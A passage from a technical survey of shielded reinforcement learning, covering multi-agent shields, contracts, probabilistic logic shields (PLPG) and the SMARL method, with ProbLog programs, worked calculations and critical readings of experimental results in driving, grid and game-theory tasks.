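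The table compares the costs of the learned policies, where lower is better. MAPPO is a standard deep-learning algorithm for several agents, and here it used penalties for unsafe states but no shield.

| Method | Ten cars | Chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading learning with shields | 26,435 | 172 |
| One central policy with shields | slightly below 71,871, the cost of random actions | 292 |
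| MAPPO without shields, best result | 16,854 | 291 |

Cascading learning clearly performed best in the plant. In the line of cars, the best MAPPO policy had a lower cost, but its cars drove very close together and risked crashing. Many other MAPPO runs had costs above 100,000, mainly because of safety penalties.

Synthesis took 6.5 seconds for the cars, since all nine could use copies of the same shield, and less than a second for the plant. These times exclude the work of finding the guarantees, which Brorholt and colleagues did by hand and describe as an art. Each agent minimises only its own cost. If every agent finds a unique best policy, no other set of policies can lower one agent's cost without raising another's, but the total cost may still be higher than necessary.

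### Contracts that the agents keep together

A fixed order does not suit every team. Adalat and colleagues allow agents to rely on each other's promises in both directions and check all the promises at once. Their contracts consist of one temporal formula per agent. For the doorway, a contract could look like this:

- Robot A: G (passed_A → ¬in_A)
- Robot B: ¬in_B W passed_A

Here "in_A" means that robot A is in the doorway, "in_B" means the same for robot B, and "passed_A" becomes true once A is through and then stays true. The operator W, "weak until", works like "until" except that the second event need not happen. B must stay out of the doorway until A has passed, and A must not come back. These requirements imply that the robots are never in the doorway at the same time, and both can get through.

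Contracts may use "next", "weak until" and "always", but "not" may appear only directly before a proposition. This fragment covers safety properties, such as the request formula with a deadline, but not liveness properties.

A program accepts a contract only if the agents' individual formulas together imply the team's safety formula and the agents can satisfy their individual formulas from the start. To check the second condition, the program combines a finite model of the environment with an automaton for each individual formula. It then looks for a winning region that contains the starting state, as in central synthesis. Unlike in central synthesis, each agent needs its own non-empty list of actions in every state of the region, and no combination of listed actions may violate an individual formula or leave the region.

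This check makes it safe for shields to rely on each other's guarantees. In the faulty doorway argument, each shield's guarantee depended on the other's, and nobody examined what would happen if both robots used their permissions. The contract check covers every combination of permitted actions, so it would find that both robots can enter at the same time and would reject those lists.

Before training, the program generates short formulas for each agent, tries combinations of them up to a fixed limit, and stores the passing combinations in a library of contracts. During training, the agents use one contract for a block of five or ten episodes. A selection rule then compares the team's recent rewards under the different contracts, favouring those that have worked well but giving a bonus to those it has rarely tried. The agents can switch contracts only between episodes, so they remain safe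 throughout.

The selection rule can assign right of way according to its effect on reward. Melcer and colleagues' algorithm might give it to either robot at the doorway, regardless of the team's reward. If a library has one contract favouring each robot, the team can try both. Adalat and colleagues prove that the team loses nothing by restricting itself to the library if some contract in it permits the best safe policy, but they do not prove that the selection rule will find that contract.

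The experiments covered six environments, in which the search considered between 2 and 12,001 contracts and accepted between 1 and 390. In one environment, two agents stand on pressure plates to hold doors open while a third runs to a goal. The safety formula requires that the runner always have a way back until it reaches the goal. A contract that commits the other two agents to staying on their plates lets the runner go through a door safely, which it couldn't do if they might step off at any moment.

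The formulas in these tests were simpler than the doorway contract. The search did not use "weak until", and the designers had already put much of the coordination into the propositions. In a warehouse task, for instance, one proposition becomes false when an empty robot keeps blocking one that is carrying a requested shelf. The safety formula only requires this proposition to always be true for every robot. It is therefore unclear how well the search would find useful contracts built from more basic propositions, such as positions and actions.

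Where ordinary local shields existed, agents with contracts earned more reward than agents using those shields, and came close to a centrally controlled team with a shield. In three environments, no ordinary local shield could enforce the safety formula. But these shields had to keep each agent safe whatever its teammates did, as with the two robots that wait forever at the doorway. Splitting a central shield into local shields with a right of way would have been a harder test for contracts, because Melcer and colleagues' algorithm always leaves at least one joint action available when a central shield exists.

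The tests are also small, with two or three agents and three training runs per setting. Training took between 0.5 and 1.04 hours with contracts, about the same as with ordinary local shields. These times exclude building the library, so we can't tell from them whether contracts are as quick to prepare as Brorholt and colleagues' shields, which took seconds for nine or ten agents.

### Shields that merge when agents meet

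The dynamic shields of Xiao and colleagues keep some central control but limit it to agents that are close together. Each agent starts with its own shield, which covers the states the agent could reach in the next few steps. At every step, a program groups the agents by position, and agents in the same group share a shield that receives all their states and proposed actions. Because a shared shield can check the joint action, no agent has to give up harmless actions in advance.

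In one task with twelve agents and known dynamics, shielded teams had no collisions, while teams trained with penalties averaged 27 to 38, depending on the learning algorithm. The method still needs fast communication within each group, and if all the agents gather in one place, their shields merge into a single central one. As the previous section explains, the limited look-ahead and any errors in a learned model also weaken the guarantee.

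### What the methods require

In the table, "absolute" means that the guarantee holds in every run, provided that the model is a sound abstraction.

| Method | Communication while acting | What each agent must observe | Model needed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting, shared information | None | The same safety-relevant information as all the others | Abstraction of the whole team | Absolute |
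| Splitting, different observations | None | Its own surroundings, possibly with some memory | The same, plus what each agent can see in each state | Absolute if the solver finds a split |
| Shields that track possible situations | None | Its own surroundings | Possible transitions and observations | No unsafe states, but the shield may run out of actions |
| Ordered guarantees | None | The variables in its own safety property | Discrete model, reduced to each agent's view | Absolute if every local shield exists |
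| Contracts | None, but agents agree on a contract between training episodes | Enough to work out its own list | Finite model of the whole team | Absolute |
| Merging shields | Within each group | Its own state, shared with the group | Known or learned dynamics | Limited by the look-ahead and the model |

Sound abstractions are hard to write. Melcer and colleagues went through several versions of theirs, each with "subtle but serious bugs", even though their environments were simple grids with two agents. In Melcer, Amato and Tripakis's *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the agents instead learn their shields without a model or a safety specification, in environments that every agent can fully observe. For settings without a model, Melcer's *Safe Multi-Agent Learning via Shielding in Decentralized Environments* aims only to make the agents as safe as possible, not to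 prevent every violation.

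## Probabilistic logic shields for one agent

Most of the shields in the last two sections either allow or forbid each action, and they need a sound model of the environment to rule out violations completely. The shield designed by Yang and colleagues needs only an estimate of how safe each action is in the current situation, but it makes risky actions less likely instead of blocking them. They designed it for a single agent, and later versions for teams build on the same formula.

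### A program in three parts

The shield is a ProbLog program that combines the agent's policy, an uncertain description of the situation and a set of safety rules. In the main example, a car approaches a red light with another car to its right. Wen-Chi Yang, the lead author, sets out all the rules in AIhub's *#IJCAI2023 distinguished paper* (2023). With slightly different names, the program looks like this:

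```
% Policy
0.1::act(nothing); 0.5::act(accelerate); 0.1::act(brake);
0.1::act(left); 0.2::act(right).

% Situation
0.8::obstacle(front).
0.2::obstacle(left).
0.5::obstacle(right).

% Safety rules
0.9::crash :- obstacle(front), act(accelerate).
0.4::crash :- obstacle(left), act(left).
0.4::crash :- obstacle(right), act(right).
safe :- \+ crash.
```

The policy is an annotated disjunction, so the car takes exactly one action in each possible world. The description of the situation reduces a camera image to three probabilities, because the rules use nothing else from the image. In the last line, `\+` means "not", so the car is safe if it does not crash.

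One neural network computes the probabilities of the five actions from each camera image, and another computes the probabilities of the three obstacles from the same image. The designer writes the rules, including the fixed values 0.9 and 0.4.

These rules contain some knowledge of how the world responds to the car's actions. But they cannot predict the car's next position or what its camera will show, so they are far less than a full model of the environment.

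### Conditioning the policy on safety

The program can now compute how safe each action is. The probability of safety is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28 for accelerating, as in the background section, 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.92 for turning left, and 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8 for turning right. Braking and doing nothing appear in no crash rule, so they count as completely safe. That may be wrong for a car rolling towards a red light, but the program contains only the dangers the designer wrote down.

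The shield multiplies each action's probability by its safety and divides by the total, 0.592:

| Action | Base policy | Safety | Product | Shielded policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.169 |
| Accelerate | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.140 | 0.236 |
| Brake | 0.1 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.169 |
| Turn left | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.092 | 0.155 |
| Turn right | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.160 | 0.270 |

In general, if π is the base policy, the shielded policy π⁺ in state s is

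π⁺(a | s) = P(safe | s, a) · π(a | s) / P_π(safe | s),

where P_π(safe | s) is the sum of the products over all actions. This sum is the safety of the base policy, meaning the probability that the next step is safe if the agent draws its action from π.

The formula is ordinary conditional probability. If 1,000 cars in this situation follow the base policy, on average 500 accelerate, and 140 of those avoid a crash. In total, an average of 592 cars avoid a crash, and the share of these that accelerated is 140/592, or 0.236. The shielded policy is therefore the base policy conditioned on the step being safe, and ProbLog can compute it with a single conditional query.

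The shield makes an action more likely if it is safer than the base policy's average, even if it is still dangerous. Turning right has a 20% chance of a crash, but the shield raises the probability of turning right from 0.2 to 0.27 because the base policy's average chance of a crash is about 41%.

The shield also cannot introduce an action that the agent never takes. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning* (Debot, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from MiniHack, a set of game environments. An agent has lava on its right with probability 0.9 and on its left with probability 0.1. Its base policy moves right with probability 0.7, down with 0.2, left with 0.1 and never up. The shield reduces "right" to 0.19 and raises "down" to 0.56 and "left" to 0.25. "Up" is safe but stays at zero, because the shield multiplies the base policy's probabilities.

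### Why modelled safety never falls

Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is at least as safe as the base policy in every state, according to the program. Let p be the safety of an action drawn at random from the base policy, so that the base policy's safety is the average E[p]. The shielded policy chooses each action with probability π(a) · p(a) / E[p]. To find its safety, we multiply by p(a) once more and add up the results:

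Σ π(a) · p(a)² / E[p] = E[p²] / E[p].

The variance of p is E[p²] − E[p]², and a variance is never negative, so E[p²] is at least E[p]². Dividing both by E[p] shows that the new safety, E[p²] / E[p], is at least the old safety, E[p].

The gain in safety is the variance of p, the probability that an action is safe, divided by its average, so the shield helps most when the agent's actions differ widely in risk. For the car, E[p²] is about 0.452, and safety rises from 0.592 to 0.763. In the lava example, it rises from 0.36 to 0.8.

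If all the actions the agent might choose are equally risky, the variance is zero and the shield does not change the policy. For example, if a car's five actions all had a safety of 0.28, its chance of a crash would stay at 72%.

The formula is undefined if E[p] is zero, because there is then no safe outcome to condition on. This happens when no action the agent might choose has any chance of being safe. Hard shields have a similar limit. Könighofer and colleagues note that a hard shield cannot be computed if no safe action exists.

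A designer can avoid the division by zero by declaring one action safe. Ascari and colleagues do this in a grid world with pedestrians, where one clause defines "stop" as safe in every situation. The total is then above zero as long as the agent sometimes stops. But in one of their two test maps, the environment forces the agent to repeat its previous move with probability 0.3. An agent that tries to stop next to a pedestrian can still hit the pedestrian, even though the program gives "stop" a safety of 1.

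The theorem is about safety according to the program, which can differ from real safety for reasons like this one. It also covers only one state at a time. A shielded agent may reach different states from an unshielded one, and those states may be more dangerous, so the theorem does not imply fewer violations over a whole run.

The improvement can also be modest. The shielded car still has a 24% chance of crashing at this one step, while a hard filter that blocked only acceleration would reduce that chance to less than 10%. Much of the safety therefore has to come from what the agent learns.

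### Two training signals

Yang and colleagues call their training method probabilistic logic policy gradient (PLPG). A policy-gradient algorithm lets the agent act, then adjusts the parameters of its policy network to make actions with good outcomes more likely. PLPG makes this adjustment to the shielded policy because that is the one the agent follows. This requires calculating how a small change in the parameters would change the shielded probabilities. ProbLog makes this possible by compiling the program into a circuit of additions and multiplications, through which the gradient can pass back to the network.

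This signal alone is not enough to make the agent safe. A policy network usually gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities in proportion to eˢᶜᵒʳᵉ. Multiplying a probability by 0.28 before rescaling has the same effect as lowering the score by about 1.27, so the network can cancel the shield by learning to raise the score by the same amount. Suppose the car could only accelerate or brake. If its base policy accelerates with probability 0.9, the shielded car accelerates with probability 0.72. If training raises the base probability to 0.99, the shielded probability rises to 0.97.

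Yang and colleagues point out that an unsafe action may get past the shield, earn a high reward and so become more likely. They therefore add a penalty of −log P(safe), where P(safe) is the safety of the shielded policy in the current state. The penalty is zero for a completely safe policy and 0.27 for the shielded car, and it grows without limit as safety approaches zero. A setting called α controls the penalty's weight relative to the reward.

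The penalty pushes the agent towards safer policies. The paper's formula for the combined gradient is easy to misread because it has a minus sign in front of the safety term, so using it for gradient ascent, as we would to increase reward, would reduce safety. To make the penalty smaller, we increase reward + α · log P(safe), with a plus sign.

The penalty depends on the safety of all available actions, including those the agent did not take, so the car can learn from the rules that accelerating is dangerous without crashing first.

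### How rejected actions can mislead learning

Yang and colleagues also argue that hard shields can prevent an agent from learning the best policy, even when their safety information is perfect. In the setup they criticise, the agent draws actions from its base policy until the shield accepts one. The learning algorithm then updates the base policy as if the accepted action had come from it directly. But the agent is actually following a different policy, in which the actions the shield rejects have probability zero.

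*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives a small example of the effect. An agent has four actions with equal scores, so each has a probability of 0.25. Forbidding one action raises the probability of each of the other three to one third. Every action earns a reward of 1, so the agent has nothing to learn.

| Change in score after one step | Chosen action | Each of the other two allowed actions | Forbidden action |
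|---|---|---|---|
| Update uses the policy the agent follows | +0.67 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Update uses the base policy | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

If the update uses the policy the agent follows, the changes cancel out over many steps, since each allowed action is chosen equally often. If it uses the base policy, the forbidden action loses 0.25 at every step and each allowed action gains about 0.08 on average, although no reward justifies either change. Subtracting the average reward first, as many algorithms do, reduces this drift.

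*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) shows that, in agents trained without any filter, penalising an action where it is invalid can also suppress it in unvisited states where it is valid. This happens because a neural network uses the same features in many states.

The example also shows that the problem lies in the update, not in the hard shield itself. Yang and colleagues state that hard shields are not differentiable, so they cannot be part of the gradient. However, Huang and Ontañón prove that an agent can learn correctly with a hard filter if the update uses the filtered probabilities. For this, the algorithm needs to know which actions are forbidden in the current state, and a shield that lists the safe actions provides that information. Könighofer and colleagues mention that several standard algorithms already have versions that accept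 such a list.

Huang and Ontañón measured the difference in a strategy game in which the agent harvests resources. With the correct update, agents mastered the task after 9% of the training time on the smallest map and 18% on the largest, compared with 12% and 49% with the mismatched update. Final rewards were similar on the three larger maps. On the smallest map, agents with the mismatched update earned more (about 60 against 40) because they learned to fetch extra resources from the other side. In this task, the mismatch mainly slowed learning. *Gym-μRTS* (2021) reports that the correct update was clearly better in the full version of the game.

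### What the convergence claim assumes

Yang and colleagues claim that PLPG converges to an optimal policy if it has perfect safety information in all states, meaning that the program correctly gives every action a safety of exactly 0 or 1. The shield then removes all unsafe actions, the penalty is zero, and PLPG becomes an ordinary policy gradient applied to the safe actions.

The claim therefore does not cover noisy sensors or graded risks, which are the reason for using a probabilistic shield. It also requires that, in every state, the agent has some chance of choosing a safe action. The theorem that Yang and colleagues cite shows that the update points in the right direction, but the algorithm may still stop at a local optimum. If safety is always 0 or 1, the shielded policy is the same as a hard-filtered one, so Huang and Ontañón's correct update would have the same guarantee.

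### The experiments

Yang and colleagues tested PLPG in three environments, each with an easier and a harder version:

- In Stars, the agent collects stars on a 15 × 15 grid and has to avoid fires that do not move. In the harder version, one move in ten goes sideways.
- In Pacman, the agent collects stars while one or two burning ghosts move around.
- In Car Racing, the agent drives around a track without touching the grass. The harder version has a curlier track.

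The experiments compared PLPG with three alternatives: PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm without safety information; a rejection-based shield that used the same sensors and rules as PLPG; and a risk-taking version of that shield, which sometimes accepts any action. Each agent trained for 600,000 steps, and each experiment used five random seeds.

Yang and colleagues report that, with perfect sensors, PLPG had 50.2% fewer violations than PPO and 25.7% fewer than the rejection-based shield. With noisy sensors, the reductions were 51.3% and 24.5%, and PLPG had 13.5% fewer violations than the risk-taking version. PLPG's rewards were similar to or slightly higher than those of the other agents.

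Yang and colleagues also publish the scores behind these averages. The table shows violations during training, scaled to between 0 and 1 in each environment.

| Environment | PPO | Rejection, perfect sensors | PLPG, perfect sensors | Rejection, noisy sensors | PLPG, noisy sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars, easier | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Stars, harder | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
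| Pacman, one ghost | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Pacman, two ghosts | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Car Racing, easier | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Car Racing, harder | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

The percentages above are best read as approximate, because averaging these scores gives reductions of 57% and 41% with perfect sensors instead of 50.2% and 25.7%. PLPG performs better on both sets of figures.

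Most of the probabilistic shield's lead over the rejection-based shield comes from Car Racing. With perfect sensors, the average gap is 0.57 there and 0.07 in the other two environments. In Car Racing, the rejection-based shield even caused more violations than unshielded PPO. Yang and colleagues explain that the sensors detect grass around the car but not its speed or friction, so an action the rules count as safe can still take the car off the track. They argue that an agent has to take some slightly unsafe actions to learn about such effects, but a hard filter blocks those actions.

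The program for Car Racing is also very simple. It treats turning left or accelerating as unsafe if there is grass on the left but not on the right, and turning right as unsafe if there is grass on the right but not on the left. If there is grass on both sides, no rule applies and every action counts as safe. The program also has a sensor for grass in front of the car, but no rule uses it. The safety estimates can therefore be wrong even with "perfect sensors", which only means that the readings are correct.

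The experiments provide less evidence about noisy sensors. In principle, PLPG should help because it uses the sensors' probabilities directly. Suppose the sensors put the probability of fire at 0.6 above the agent and 0.4 to its right. The designer of a rejection-based shield has to round these numbers to 1 and 0, so the shield treats a move to the right as completely safe despite the 40% risk. But the noisy sensors in these tests were more than 99% accurate, and the rejection-based shield averaged slightly fewer violations with them (0.55) than with perfect ones (0.58). PLPG's advantage was about the same in both cases, so it probably has little to do with noise.

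### How much each signal contributes

To test whether the agent needs both training signals, Yang and colleagues removed one at a time. With perfect sensors, full PLPG had 24.7% fewer violations than an agent trained with only the penalty and 10.8% fewer than one trained with only the gradient through the shield. With noisy sensors, the reductions were 25.5% and 15.5%.

The easier version of Stars shows why the penalty matters. With perfect sensors, the gradient through the shield was enough to avoid all violations, because the shield removed every unsafe move. With noisy sensors, the same agent had a violation score of 0.29 and a reward score of 0.95. Adding the penalty reduced violations to 0.01 and reward to 0.74. This fits the car calculation above, in which an agent can learn to cancel a shield that leaves dangerous actions possible.

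The combination was less clearly useful in other experiments. The penalty made almost no difference in Pacman. On the easier racing track with perfect sensors, an agent with only the penalty had a higher reward score than full PLPG (1.00 against 0.62) and a lower violation score (0.14 against 0.21).

The weight α also needs tuning. Yang and colleagues tried 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5, and generally got the best results between 0.1 and 1. A larger weight does not always make the agent safer. On the harder track with noisy sensors, raising α from 0.5 to 5 increased the violation score from 0.17 to 0.77 and cut the reward score from 0.74 to 0.21. For the main comparison, they used a value of α that gave few violations in each environment. This gives PLPG some advantage over PPO and the plain rejection-based shield, which had no comparable safety setting to tune.

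Debot and colleagues later built the shields into software for designing MiniHack environments, including one with a slippery floor and one with monsters that chase the agent. They report that shielded agents learn faster than agents that only receive penalties for unsafe behaviour. A designer can also change the rules, or add lava and monsters, without retraining the agent. All their agents have perfect sensors, so this work does not test the shields under sensor noise either.

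### Looking several steps ahead

A shield that checks only the next step can miss a danger two steps away. Suppose a ghost in Pacman is two cells to the agent's right. All four neighbouring cells are empty, so a program with sensors for only these cells classifies every move as safe. But if the agent moves right and the ghost moves left, they collide.

To prevent this, Yang and colleagues wrote a program that looks two steps ahead. It has 12 sensors, one for each cell one or two moves away. It assumes the agent takes its chosen action and then stays where it is, while the ghosts can move to any neighbouring cell at each step. The program is rather cautious because it treats every cell a ghost could reach as dangerous, without estimating which way the ghost is likely to go.

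Longer look-ahead needs more sensors and a much larger circuit:

| Steps ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Seconds to compile | Seconds to evaluate | Reward score | Violation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 1.70 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 15.94 | 27.39 | – | – |

The second step reduces the violation score the most, by 0.17, and the third reduces it by another 0.08. In the main comparison, PLPG's result for Pacman with one ghost is the two-step score of 0.65, so it depends on looking ahead.

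The program needs to compile the circuit only once, because it can reuse it for every state with new numbers from the networks. Evaluation is the bigger problem, since the agent needs it throughout training. If each of the 600,000 training steps required a separate 27.39-second evaluation, the evaluations alone would take about 190 days. There are no reward or violation scores for four steps.

Four steps would also be too few for many tasks, such as braking in time for a light that may turn red. Ascari and colleagues therefore keep the one-step program and let the agent learn the longer-term risk from experience, which avoids compiling ever larger circuits.

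## Probabilistic logic shields for several agents

The shield in the last section reweights a single agent's choices. In *Think Smart, Act SMARL!*, Chatterji and Acar (2024) gave every agent in a team such a shield and called the result shielded multi-agent reinforcement learning, or SMARL. They revised the paper in 2025 and published the conference version that year as *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

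### One shield per agent

At each step, every agent computes its base policy from its own observations and passes it to its own ProbLog program, along with readings from a few sensors. The program reweights the policy as before, and the agent draws its action from the result. All agents do this at the same time, and nothing checks the resulting joint action. Chatterji and Acar liken this design to factored shields, although neighbouring factored shields compare their outputs whenever a robot crosses a border, while SMARL's shields don't exchange anything.

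The word "safe" also has a broader meaning here, covering any rule the designer wants the agents to follow. In most of the experiments, that rule is to cooperate. A high safety score therefore means that the agents follow the rules in their programs, not that they have few accidents.

The agents learn independently with either PPO or Q-learning. In some PPO versions they share the critic network, and in others they share both the critic and the actor.

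### A penalty for Q-learning

Yang and colleagues defined their training method only for policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO. Q-learning derives its policy from value estimates and has no policy network to adjust, so the gradient through the shield isn't available in the same form. Chatterji and Acar keep the other training signal, the safety penalty, and add it to the error that Q-learning minimises:

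(r + γX − Q(s, a))² − α · log P(safe | s).

The first term is the usual squared error between the estimate Q(s, a) and its target, which is the reward r plus the discounted value X of the next state. Depending on the version, X is either the highest estimate in that state or the estimate for the action the agent takes there. The second term is the penalty, again weighted by α.

Chatterji and Acar prove that this method converges to an optimal safe policy if the safety information is perfect. In that case, the penalty is zero, as in PLPG, and the method reduces to ordinary Q-learning on the safe actions.

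The proof covers one agent in a finite environment with fixed probabilities, so the result doesn't carry over to several agents that learn at the same time. Which actions count towards the "highest estimate" also matters. Suppose every safe action in a state is worth −1 and a forbidden action starts with an estimate of 0. The agent never takes the forbidden action, so that estimate stays at 0. If the maximum includes it, the agent will always overestimate the state's value.

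Before using the method with teams, Chatterji and Acar tested it on a single agent in CartSafe. The agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole, and the cart should stay out of the outer quarters of the screen. Inside these quarters, the shield treats a push towards the edge as unsafe with a probability that depends on the cart's position, rising from 0 at the centre of the screen to 1 at the edge.

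Shielded Q-learning was generally no safer than unshielded Q-learning. All versions had safety scores above 0.9 for most of the training, which suggests that the task was easy. The shield made PPO clearly safer. Shielded PPO agents followed the rules almost perfectly within ten training episodes, while unshielded PPO had a final safety score of about 0.88. However, the shielded agents earned less reward.

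Chatterji and Acar attribute this to Q-learning receiving safety information only through the penalty. The way Q-learning picks actions probably matters too. By the end of training in many of the tests, the agent chose at random only 1% of the time and otherwise took the action with the highest estimated value. If the cart is three quarters of the way to the right edge and the agent prefers to push right, its base policy pushes right with probability 0.995. The shield rates this action 0.25 safe, but after reweighting, the agent still pushes right with probability 0.98. During evaluation the agent never chose at random, so the shield had no second action to shift probability to. The penalty also has little effect here, because a small change in the estimates usually doesn't change which one is highest.

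The only other test of shielded Q-learning was a game in which the shield forbade one of two actions outright. The penalty is zero in that case, so neither experiment shows that the penalty itself helps.

### Choosing between equilibria

Most of the team experiments use games with more than one equilibrium. The simplest is Stag-Hunt. Two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can only catch together, and a hare, which each can catch alone. Each agent's payoffs are:

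| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4 | −1 |
| **Hunt hare** | 2 | 2 |

The payoff of −1 for hunting stag alone follows from the equilibria that Chatterji and Acar list. These are both hunting stag, both hunting hare, and a mixed equilibrium in which each hunts stag 60% of the time. Against a partner who hunts stag 60% of the time, both choices have an expected payoff of 2, since hunting stag gives 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 1 = 2.

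The payoffs also explain why learning agents tend to end up hunting hares. At first, both agents choose roughly at random. Hunting stag is then worth 1.5 on average and hunting hare is worth 2, so each agent shifts towards hares, which makes hunting stag even less attractive to the other.

A shield can change this. Chatterji and Acar's first shield has one rule, which marks "hare" as unsafe. The table shows results for PPO over the last 50 training episodes, each of 25 games. "Share of stag" is the average probability of hunting stag.

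| Shield | Reward per game | Share of stag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99 | 0.01 |
| Forbids hare | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| Steers towards 60/40 | 2.57 | 0.58 |

The shield guarantees the reward of 4.00, because an agent that may not hunt hare has only one action left, and two such agents earn 4 in every game without learning anything. The experiment confirms that the shield works as programmed, but a designer could get the same result by removing hare hunting from the game.

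A weaker shield would test equilibrium selection better. If the shields assigned safety probabilities of 0.6 to "hare" and 1 to "stag", two agents with 50/50 base policies would each hunt stag with probability 0.625. Hunting stag gives the higher expected reward once the other agent does so more than 60% of the time, so ordinary reward could then teach both agents to hunt stag. Once they had learned this, neither would gain by switching, even without a shield. One way to check whether a shield has selected an equilibrium would be to remove it after training and see whether the agents keep playing that equilibrium.

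### Steering towards a 60/40 mix

The third row of the table comes from a more ambitious shield. No single action can violate a 60/40 mix, because the mix concerns how often the agent chooses each action. Chatterji and Acar therefore record each agent's last 50 actions (two episodes) and compare their frequencies with the target. They give the differences to the program as sensor readings.

Suppose an agent hunted stag in 45 of its last 50 games. Its frequency of 0.9 is 0.3 above the target, and its frequency for hare, 0.1, is 0.3 below the target of 0.4. With simpler names, the program then looks like this:

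```
% Policy
0.9::act(stag); 0.1::act(hare).

% Distance from the target mix
0.3::off(stag).
0.3::off(hare).

% Safety rules
unsafe :- act(stag), off(stag).
unsafe :- act(hare), off(hare).
safe :- \+ unsafe.
```

The first rule makes hunting stag unsafe with a probability equal to the distance between the recorded and intended frequencies of stag, and the second does the same for hare. The shield is supposed to correct an agent more strongly the further its recorded behavior is from the intended mix.

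But this program can't correct anything. With only two actions, an agent that chooses one too often must choose the other too rarely by the same amount, so the two readings are always equal. In the example, both actions have a safety of 0.7, so reweighting them leaves the policy at 0.9 and 0.1. The penalty doesn't help either, because the policy's safety is 0.7 whatever the agent does next.

The problem arises because the sensors measure the size of the difference but not its direction. The problem disappears if they measure only overuse, which makes `off(stag)` 0.3 and `off(hare)` 0. The shielded agent then hunts stag with probability 0.63 / 0.73, or about 0.86, and the correction continues until the record matches the target.

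The measured share of 0.58 is close to the intended 0.6 and far from the 0.01 of unshielded agents, so the code that Chatterji and Acar ran probably differs from the published formulas. The reward of 2.57 per game is also surprisingly high, since two agents that independently hunt stag 58% of the time would earn about 1.94. Rewards varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.48, but the gap suggests that the agents often hunted stag at the same time rather than choosing independently.

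### Games in which the shield dictates the outcome

Centipede is a game about trust over time, in which two players take turns to continue or stop while a pot of money grows. A player who stops gets half the pot plus 1, and the other gets half the pot minus 1. If nobody stops, they split the final pot equally. In Chatterji and Acar's version, the pot starts at 1 and grows by 2 per turn. Both players get a turn in each of the 50 steps, so if nobody stops, the pot reaches 201 and each player gets 100.50.

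The shield makes "stop" unsafe, which again leaves only one action. The table shows the average rewards in evaluation.

| Learning algorithm | No shield | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 42.83 | 100.50 |
| Q-learning, mostly highest estimate | 34.70 | 100.50 |
| Q-learning, graded probabilities | 30.10 | 100.50 |

Every shielded pair scored exactly 100.50 because the program allowed no other result. The unshielded scores varied widely, with standard deviations between about 36 and 47, because some pairs learned to play to the end while others stopped early. If both players choose at random, they both continue with probability 0.25 at each step, so they reach the tenth step only once in about 262,000 games. Without a shield, agents therefore rarely discover how much they could earn by continuing.

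With the payoffs Chatterji and Acar use, stopping at once and continuing to the end are both equilibria of this game, although they describe only the first as an equilibrium. The last player faces a pot of 199 and gets 100.50 whether it stops or continues. If it continues, every earlier player earns more by continuing. So the shield does select the better of the two equilibria here, but it does so by forcing the players to continue.

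In the public goods game, by contrast, cooperation may not be an equilibrium. Two agents have 2 coins each and can contribute or keep them. The game multiplies the contributions by a factor f and divides the result equally. With f = 1.5, both agents get 3 if both contribute and 2 if neither does. If only one contributes, it gets 1.5 and the other gets 3.5. An agent always earns more by keeping its coins when f is below 2, but contributing increases the pair's total when f is above 1.

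The factor varies at every step around an average, with a standard deviation of 1, and the agents can see it. Unshielded agents learn to respond to its current value, keeping their coins when it is below 1 and contributing them when it is above 2. Chatterji and Acar wanted the agents to follow the long-run average instead. Their shield estimates this average from all the values so far. It treats keeping coins as unsafe if the estimate is at least 1, and contributing them as unsafe otherwise.

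The rule is strictest when the current factor equals the estimated average, and the wrong action then has a safety of 0. When the factor is one standard deviation from the average, that action has a safety of about 0.68, so the agent has more freedom to respond to an unusual value.

The shield steers agents towards the equilibrium for the average factor when that average is below 1 or above 2. Between 1 and 2, the only such equilibrium is for both agents to keep their coins, but the shield makes them contribute. Chatterji and Acar say that the shield steers agents towards the equilibrium, but they acknowledge that it errs on the side of cooperation in this range.

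Shielded agents cooperated more steadily than unshielded ones and mostly earned at least as much. When the factor averaged 0.5, shielded agents earned slightly less because they kept their coins even at the occasional steps when it was high.

### Hunting on a grid

The grid version of Stag-Hunt leaves more for the agents to learn. Two agents move around a 5 × 5 grid with one stag and two plants. An agent that steps on a plant earns 2. If both step on the stag at the same time, each earns 10, but an agent that steps on it alone loses 2. The stag stays where it is until an agent tries to hunt it, and then reappears somewhere else. An episode lasts 200 steps.

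Chatterji and Acar wrote two shields for this game. The strong shield has three rules:

- If the stag isn't next to the agent, the agent must move towards it.
- If the stag is next to the agent but not the other agent, the agent must wait.
- If the stag is next to both agents, the agent must move onto it.

The weak shield contains only the last rule. When the stag isn't nearby, every action is safe, so the agents have to learn from reward alone to approach it.

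| | No shield | Weak shield | Strong shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants harvested | 18.74 | 18.73 | 11.33 |
| Stags | 0.09 | 12.80 | 77.32 |
| Penalties for hunting alone | 5.50 | 14.25 | 11.07 |
| Reward per agent in training | 13.71 | 68.48 | 386.86 |

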